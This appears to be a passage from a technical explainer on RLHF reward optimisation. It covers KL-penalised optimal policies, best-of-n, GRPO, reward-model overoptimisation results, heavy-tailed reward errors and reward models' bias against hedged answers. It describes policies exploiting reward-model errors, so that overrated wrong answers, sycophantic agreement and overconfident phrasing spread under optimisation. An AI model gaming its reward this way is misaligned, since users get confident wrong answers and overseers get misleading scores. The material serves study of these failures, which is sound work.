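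A modest bias in the reward scores has more effect when the reference policy's answers vary. If a user asks for the president's name a week after a change of government, the reference policy may divide its answers among several names and a few admissions of doubt, and the bias then largely determines which of these the trained policy gives. If the user asks for the capital of France, the reference policy answers "Paris" almost every time, so the same bias has very little effect. How much the answers vary is only a rough guide to what the policy has learned. A policy that always gives the same wrong name is as hard to change as one that always gives the right name, and a policy that has learned the right name may still add a reminder to some answers and not others.

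The protection is also weaker than it looks for rare behaviours that do serious harm. If a harmful behaviour rises from 1% to 7% of answers, the average answer changes little, but there are seven times as many harmful ones. With β = 0.1, even a behaviour found in one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers appears in almost every answer after training. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a very large β leaves the reference policy unchanged, while a β close to zero gives plain reward maximisation among the answers that the reference policy can produce.

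The rule applies to each prompt separately, so the overall rate isn't enough to predict the change. In the example with β = 0.5, a reference policy that adds the reminder to 30% of its answers on every prompt rises to 76%. A reference policy that always adds it on three prompts in ten, and never on the other seven, also has an overall rate of 30%, but its rate stays at 30%.

For the same reason, a given β changes some policies more than others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) applies the odds formula to a checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A policy that starts at 10% correct answers needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90%. One that starts at 50% needs about 0.45, and one that starts at 90% needs no optimisation. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target share of correct answers and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate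 of the starting share.

### Weak optimisation and the reward gap

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The covariance with the exponential then reduces to a covariance with the reward itself:

$$p^* - p \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, r)}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\;\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average learned reward of answers that show the behaviour minus the average for those that do not. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour therefore becomes more common if its answers score higher on average. With a gap of 1 point, β = 10 and a behaviour that starts in 30% of answers, the approximation gives a rise of 2.1 percentage points, which agrees with the exact formula to one decimal place. At β = 0.1 it would give an impossible rise of 210 points, so it cannot be used there to estimate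 the size of the change.

The reward gap is much easier to estimate than an average of exponentials, which a few extreme scores can dominate. Researchers can sample answers with and without the behaviour, score them and compare their average scores. When Shapira and colleagues did this for answers that endorsed users' mistakes, the sign of the gap predicted whether best-of-n sampling made such answers more or less common.

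A related result holds at every strength of optimisation. If $\pi_\beta$ is the exact solution for a given β, and $1/\beta$ measures how strongly developers optimise, then

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$$

A little more optimisation makes a behaviour more common if the current policy's answers that show the behaviour receive a higher average reward than those that don't. The same reward gap among the reference policy's answers determines only whether the behaviour becomes more common at the first step. Optimisation changes which answers each group contains, so the gap can shrink or change sign.

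### How a few overrated answers can reverse the direction

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the gap changes sign. The change can be abrupt, as a numerical version of their case illustrates. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and every correct answer scores 1 point. Of the incorrect answers, 99% score 0, and the remaining 1% score 5 because they are in a format that the reward model badly overrates. If the reference policy's correct and incorrect answers are paired at random, the reward model scores the correct one higher in 99% of pairs. The average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0.05 for incorrect ones, a gap of 0.95 in favour of correct answers.

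| | Correct | Incorrect, ordinary | Incorrect, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 69.3% | 0.7% |
| β = 2 | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| β = 1 | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| β = 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 98% |

Optimisation first improves accuracy, as the reward gap predicts, because ordinary incorrect answers become less common. Meanwhile, the share of overrated answers grows much faster than the share of correct ones. At a β of about 1.56, overrated answers make up a fifth of the incorrect answers, which raises the average reward of incorrect answers to 1 and closes the gap. Accuracy falls as β decreases further, and below a β of about 0.96 it is lower than before training. At a β of 0.5, the policy is almost always wrong.

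This happens because the weighting is exponential. At β = 0.5, an answer that scores 5 has a weight of about 22,000, while one that scores 1 has a weight of 7.4, so seven overrated answers in a thousand are enough to outweigh all the others. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, a theoretical analysis of reward learning. A small average error on the reference policy's answers does not guarantee a good trained policy, because exponential weighting can magnify mild errors where the reward is high.

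Strong optimisation can also remove a fault that weak optimisation made worse, if the rare, highly scored answers are correct and well explained. The outcome depends on whether answers with the fault or answers without it have the more extreme high scores. For three randomly chosen prompts, Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores of answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The distributions were lopsided to different degrees, which makes reversals between weak and strong optimisation plausible in real reward models, but three prompts are too few to show how common they are.

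Rare answers also make the change hard to forecast. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and weights them by their exponentiated reward, which approximates the exact solution without training a policy. Developers could use the same method to estimate how a behaviour would change, but the sample would probably miss an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts. If that answer scored 10 points above the rest, the exact solution with β = 0.5 would give it more than 99% of the time.

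### The best-of-n version

For best-of-n sampling, the factor $n\,U^{n-1}$, with $U$ again the share of the policy's answers that score no higher, takes the place of $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, and the same subtraction gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = n\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

If every answer with the reminder ranks above every answer without it, best-of-$n$ returns an answer with the reminder whenever at least one of the $n$ answers contains it. With $n = 16$, a reminder that appears in 1% of sampled answers appears in 15% of returned answers, and one that appears in 30% of sampled answers appears in 99.7% of returned answers. These rates are the same whether the bias is 1 point or a hundredth of a point, because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking.

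Increasing $n$ in best-of-n can also improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. With the reward model that overrates one incorrect answer in a hundred, the share of correct answers rises from 30% to 74% with $n = 4$ and 89% with $n = 16$. It then falls to 64% with $n = 64$ and 17% with $n = 256$, because a larger sample is more likely to include an overrated answer. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so a score of 1.1 for the overrated answers would do as much damage as a score of 5.

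### Where training departs from the formula

The covariance rule is exact for best-of-n, because that method only draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. For a trained policy, the rule relies on two assumptions that real training violates, namely that training reaches the exact optimum and that it can set the answers to each prompt independently of the answers to other prompts.

Dymetman gives two reasons why a policy misses the optimum. The network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and gradient-based training may not find the best distribution it can represent. In a small experiment, he used all 27 possible three-symbol sequences from a set of three symbols and rewarded those whose first and last symbols matched. The reference policy produced a match about 35% of the time. The trained policy chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it couldn't compare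 the last symbol with the first.

Strong optimisation raised the share of matching sequences to nearly 100%, as the odds formula predicts. But the exact solution preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers, and the trained policy did not. At β = 0.2 the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. Dymetman reports that a policy able to represent the ideal distribution also collapsed under strong optimisation. The covariance rule may therefore predict a rewarded behaviour well but miss a loss of variety among equally rewarded answers.

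Full-sized training runs show similar losses. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the KL divergence in both directions and found that under standard penalties the policy abandoned some of the reasoning paths that the reference policy used. The penalty discourages answers that the reference policy would rarely give, but does little to stop the policy from dropping answers that the reference often gave. Much stronger penalties kept training stable only by holding the policy so close to the reference that it could not improve. However, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that if a policy stays within a given KL budget and earns nearly as much reward as the optimal policy for that budget, it must also be close to that optimal policy in KL divergence. The formula should therefore be a good guide when training comes close to the best achievable reward.

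The choice of algorithm can matter even if training runs to completion. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out which policies GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring its limit on step size. These policies do not follow the exponential formula. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation effectively multiplies β by the spread of the rewards, so the penalty weakens as the policy's answers become more alike. GRPO's penalty also acts like the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, the opposite direction from the usual objective.

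For a prompt with only two levels of reward and very large groups, the share of higher-scoring answers settles at

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta^2 p + 1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)}}{2\,(1+\beta^2)}$$

This formula does not include the size of the reward difference. With β = 0.5, it and the corresponding formula for groups of two give the following results.

| Share under the reference policy | Exact solution, 1-point difference | GRPO, groups of two, any difference | GRPO, very large groups, any difference |
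|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| 30% | 76% | 71% | 90% |

Under GRPO, a reference policy that hardly ever shows a behaviour therefore protects against it much less than the exponential formula implies. With large groups and a β of 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library, the total probability of the higher-scoring answers would end up above 99.8%, however rare they were under the reference policy, as long as it gave them at all.

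This effect is weaker with real rewards, because answers differ in many ways that affect their scores. Those differences add to the standard deviation, so a slight bias in favour of reminders stays slight after the division. Rare behaviours also take time to spread. A group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and developers may stop training long before the policy settles. Where it settles may depend on how training went, since *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that the equation for GRPO's success rate can have several solutions. According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO with the usual KL penalty but without the division produces a policy like the exponential one. Dymetman notes that some developers recommend dropping the penalty entirely, in which case there is no β to put into the formula.

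A trained language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so the assumption that prompts are independent fails. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how a small GRPO step on the answers to one prompt changes the probability of an answer to another. The covariance rule omits this effect. It predicts no change on a prompt where reminders bring no extra reward, but the trained policy may start adding them there because they earned a higher score on other prompts.

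## How reward errors grow as optimisation continues

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is an average over answers sampled from earlier models. Optimisation changes how often the model being trained gives each answer. As the covariance rule implies, this can make overrated answers more common, which raises the average error even though no individual score has changed.

### A limit on the average error

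A short calculation shows how far the average error can rise. Let $e(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the reward model's error, where $r^*$ is the true reward. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the preference data, and $D_\pi$ the distribution that the policy produces. The ratio $w = D_\pi / D_{\text{train}}$ is then the number of times more common a given prompt and answer have become. Averaging the error over the policy's answers gives the same result as averaging it over the training data with each item weighted by $w$, a step known as importance weighting:

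$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The weights average 1, so the mean of $w^2$ is 1 plus the variance of $w$. Statisticians call this variance the χ² divergence. Hence

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

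The first factor starts at 1 and grows as the policy moves away from the training distribution. The second is the root-mean-square error on that distribution. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this bound in a larger analysis of RLHF.

The reward model that overrated one incorrect answer in a hundred illustrates the bound. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the preference data consisted of the reference policy's own answers. The reward model's only error is to give 0.7% of answers a reward of 5 instead of 0, so its root-mean-square error is 0.42.

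| Policy | Growth factor | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| β = 2 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 4.9 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| β = 0.5 | 11.7 | 4.91 | 4.91 |

The actual error is well below the bound when optimisation is weak, but almost equal to it when optimisation is strong. This is because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when the weights are proportional to the errors, and a policy that has moved nearly all its probability to the overrated answers nearly meets this condition.

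Tang and colleagues also split the growth factor into one part for changed prompts and another for changed answers, and show that the factor is at most the product of the two. If legal questions make up 1% of the preference data but 25% of what users ask, the prompt part is about 2.6. Multiplying this by the factor of 4.9 from the row for β = 1 gives an upper limit on the average error of almost 13 times the root-mean-square error on the training data. Training on more prompts, or sampling more answers to each, reduces the random noise in the policy's measured reward but does not change this error.

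The bound is hard to use as a safety check. Preference labels do not reveal the true reward, so developers can't measure the root-mean-square error directly. If the policy gives answers that had no chance of appearing in the preference data, the χ² divergence is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. The bound also counts harmless errors, such as one that raises the reward for every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

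Higuchi and colleagues analyse the same trade-off theoretically in a small neural network. Lowering β moves the policy towards better answers but also multiplies the harm from whatever the network has failed to learn, so a given reward model works only for a limited range of β. One possible remedy is to fit the reward model more closely where rewards are high, but if an earlier, imperfect reward model is used to identify those regions, its mistakes narrow the usable range.

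### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

Most later work on overoptimisation builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the true reward throughout training would have required too many human judgements, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

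The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Roughly, $a$ determines the early gains and $b$ determines how quickly errors reduce them. Setting each derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n, with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning, with a gain of $b\,d$.

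If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so developers would reach the peak with about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at $d = 5$, but that would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

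The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the gold score for samples of up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak higher and later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score after optimisation, but a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but both peaked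 at nearly the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same learned reward. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and a KL limit found safe for one may not be safe for the other.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored that answer at 0.48. Out of 100, the reward model's top answer was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an account of how potholes let in water and damage vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model also had faults.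 The experiment measured departures from the gold model's scores, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any gap between the labels and what people want would add to the overoptimisation they found.

Random noise in the reward cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. Among answers with learned reward $s$, the average true reward is then

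$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of learned reward raises the true reward by half a point, so the true reward grows more slowly but never falls. Where the true reward does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a change in how the two rewards relate once the answers no longer resemble the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping.

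New comparisons can restore some of the lost accuracy. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of $b\,d \ln k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The experiment tested neither assumption, but the prediction is consistent with Lambert's advice to collect comparisons again as the model changes.

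### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. Its theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and only a share $p$ of them are candidates for any particular prompt. The data therefore help to choose among about $2pM$ candidates, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling, and the lower of the two applies:

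$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't increase the true reward, however well the developers use their data. If $p$ is 1%, this limit is 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000. The ceiling on the gain rises from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. Each doubling of the data raises the limit on KL divergence by about 0.7 nats, which corresponds to doubling $n$ in best-of-n sampling.

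The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the gold model's choices. For each trained model, they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80%, and a straight line 57%.

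Very slow growth therefore fits much better than steady growth, but the results distinguish less clearly between the two slow curves, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels contained no noise. When the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and for the smallest reward model $\ln M$ fitted slightly better. The labels came from a model rather than from people, and no run trained a policy. The theory also proves that, with enough well-chosen comparisons, the gain can come within a constant factor of the ceiling. It doesn't predict how quickly the true reward falls when developers optimise past the peak.

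### When a KL penalty protects the true reward

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, at a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore much like that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Whether a penalty can work at all depends partly on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish between light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

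Their proof uses a policy that assigns total probability $1/t$ to answers with an error above some large threshold $t$ and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. Because error adds at least $t$ points to the learned reward of each of these answers, the average learned reward rises by about 1 point or more. If these answers originally had total probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{tq}$. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

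| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to reach a given learned reward shrinks towards zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme errors. A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy, with no gain in true reward. Increasing the KL penalty weight β doesn't remove this possibility. Training might not find such a policy, since many others also score well. Capping the reward would rule out such policies, but a cap can distort the reward when some outcomes really are far better than others.

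Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors and a true reward that has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls.

They then examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that it badly overrated found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. The chat model was so unlikely to produce this string that giving it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02 points. The search found no sign of heavy tails in these reward models, but it covered only a tiny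 fraction of possible strings.

If light tails are typical, heavy tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except those within one standard deviation of the average. The scores for these mediocre answers contain random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers that deserve such scores are much rarer. However high the selected scores are, the average true reward of the selected answers never exceeds one standard deviation above the mean. Checking only for bias or extreme errors would not reveal this problem.

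Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that does not require independent errors. They assume that the learned and true rewards have correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's answers. Measuring each reward in units of its standard deviation there, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in learned reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

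where χ² is the divergence of the policy from the reference policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the learned reward by 2 standard deviations. If the χ² divergence is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If it is 16, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee holds only while the learned reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations for each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers can measure both of these quantities, but they have to estimate the correlation, which involves the unobserved true reward.

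The χ² divergence penalises newly common answers far more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example with the overrated answers, the policy at β = 0.5 gives them about 140 times as often as the reference policy does. Its χ² divergence is about 137, while its KL divergence is 4.8 nats, because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio rather than the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising χ² instead of KL.

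The researchers tested both penalties with a large reward model supplying the true reward and a smaller one supplying the learned reward. The policy scored 16.37 on the true reward before training. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, with each penalty at its best setting. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). The researchers chose the best settings using the true reward, which developers normally don't have. The result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same KL divergence, because a penalty can prevent a policy's true reward from falling when it trains for too long, even if stopping at the right moment would have worked equally well.

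Both penalties limit how far the policy moves, even towards answers that the reward model scores correctly, and neither makes the reward model more accurate. By contrast, developers use methods such as ensembles to try to identify which scores they should distrust.

### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is still informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models that better predicted the gold model's choices tended to produce better results under best-of-n. There was weak evidence that the size of the prediction error mattered more than whether it came from a small model or a small dataset. Those reward models all shared one architecture and one source of labels, and the connection is weaker across more varied reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three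 earlier studies in which a more accurate reward model did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

Part of the reason is that benchmarks use other prompts and other models' answers. Razin and colleagues identify another reason, which would remain even if the test data matched the training run perfectly. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while the policy's updates also depend on the size of the gap. They measure these gaps with the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers to a prompt. When the variance is low, the answers the policy is likely to give all score about the same, so training changes the policy slowly.

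Suppose three replies to the question about the South African president have scores between −1 and 1. The true ranking is the correct name first, an outdated name second and a string of gibberish last. The policy gives the correct name 40% of the time, the outdated name nearly 60% of the time and gibberish almost never.

| Reward model | Correct name | Outdated name | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
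|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.00002 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.96 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly, but almost its entire scale goes to separating gibberish from the rest. The second wrongly scores gibberish above an outdated name, but this hardly matters because the policy almost never produces gibberish. The second model's scores for the correct and outdated names are 200 times as far apart as the first's, so if the developers train without a KL penalty and take very small steps, the odds of the correct name at first rise 200 times as fast with the second model as with the first.

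Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the guaranteed minimum time is ten times as long. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but raises it much faster. The proof of this second result assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real language model.

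Razin and colleagues ran experiments using models with up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a learned reward with higher variance gave a better policy than training directly on the true reward. They report that the implications of their theory also held for GRPO, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would seem to cancel the effect of low variance.

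Large errors also raise a reward's variance, so high variance alone does not show that the reward is good. In the earlier example, the reward that overrates one incorrect answer in a hundred has a variance of 0.36 under the reference policy, while the true reward has a variance of 0.21. Someone choosing between them by variance alone would pick the flawed reward, although strong optimisation against it leaves the policy almost always wrong.

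The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates one language model's answers may give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers of another. This can happen when the reward model has learned to distinguish poor answers from acceptable ones and the second language model rarely gives poor ones. Razin and colleagues prove that different reward models can work best for different starting policies, so a single benchmark ranking cannot identify the best reward model for every policy.

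## Stated confidence and its match with accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A common explanation for overconfident chatbots is that raters dislike hedged answers, reward models learn to score them low, and optimisation then produces a policy that sounds sure when it shouldn't. Researchers have tested each step, and the evidence that reward models penalise hedging is much stronger than the evidence that raters dislike it.

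Confidence can mean the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. It can also mean what the model writes about its own certainty, as a percentage or in a phrase like "I'm fairly sure". For either kind, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

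$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. If its accuracy rises to 75% and its stated confidence stays at 90%, the ECE halves to 0.15. A model that stated 60% every time and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to trust. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

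### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I think it's", and for expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72% respectively. In direct comparisons, raters slightly preferred plain statements to either.

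With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, these figures imply that raters rejected about 53% of the hedged texts. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of only 0.12 points. Even this may overstate how much raters disliked hedging, because the answers also differed in other ways. People and models may hedge more when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong.

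A policy can sound certain without claiming to be. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the opening words of an AI's replies to questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was something like "I'm certain it's", but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Training that only removes hedges would therefore be enough to make readers trust more of a model's answers.

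### How reward models score hedges

The same study tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant that was trained on the four datasets. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. These scores imply that raters would prefer a plain answer to a hedged one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they do in the data. One reason may be that the test replies contained only an opening phrase and no answer, unlike the replies in the training data.

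Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by changing nothing else in the answers. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a confidence score to each, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two versions of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer had the low score and the rejected answer the high one, the reward models preferred the rejected answer much more often than they had before the scores were added. Preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so the reward models must have generalised a preference learned elsewhere, perhaps from the wording of ordinary answers or from pretraining.

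Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct and incorrect answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. A reward model that knows the answer should, they argue, rank the four versions in this order:

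$$r(\text{correct}) \;\ge\; r(\text{correct, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \;\ge\; r(\text{incorrect})$$

All five reward models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, contrary to the last part of this ordering. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often preferred a wrong answer to a hedged correct one.

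A policy can't see in advance whether its answer is correct, so what matters is the average effect of a hedge. Let $a$ be the score that a hedge costs when the answer is correct, $b$ the score it gains when the answer is wrong, and $p$ the probability that the answer is correct. Hedging raises the expected score when

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,a > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

When $a = b$, the policy maximises its expected score by hedging whenever its answer is more likely wrong than right. But $b$ is negative wherever a reward model scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. If $a$ is positive there, hedging lowers the expected score at every value of $p$, so optimisation discourages it even when the policy is almost certainly wrong.

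Fein and colleagues also added the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A useful reward model would prefer the high label mainly on questions where it could pick out the correct answer itself. The rank correlation between preferring the high label and picking out the correct answer was 0.35 for the best of the five models and close to zero for the worst. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activations reduced the bias against hedges in all five, so part of that bias has a simple form inside the models.

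### Token probabilities before and after post-training

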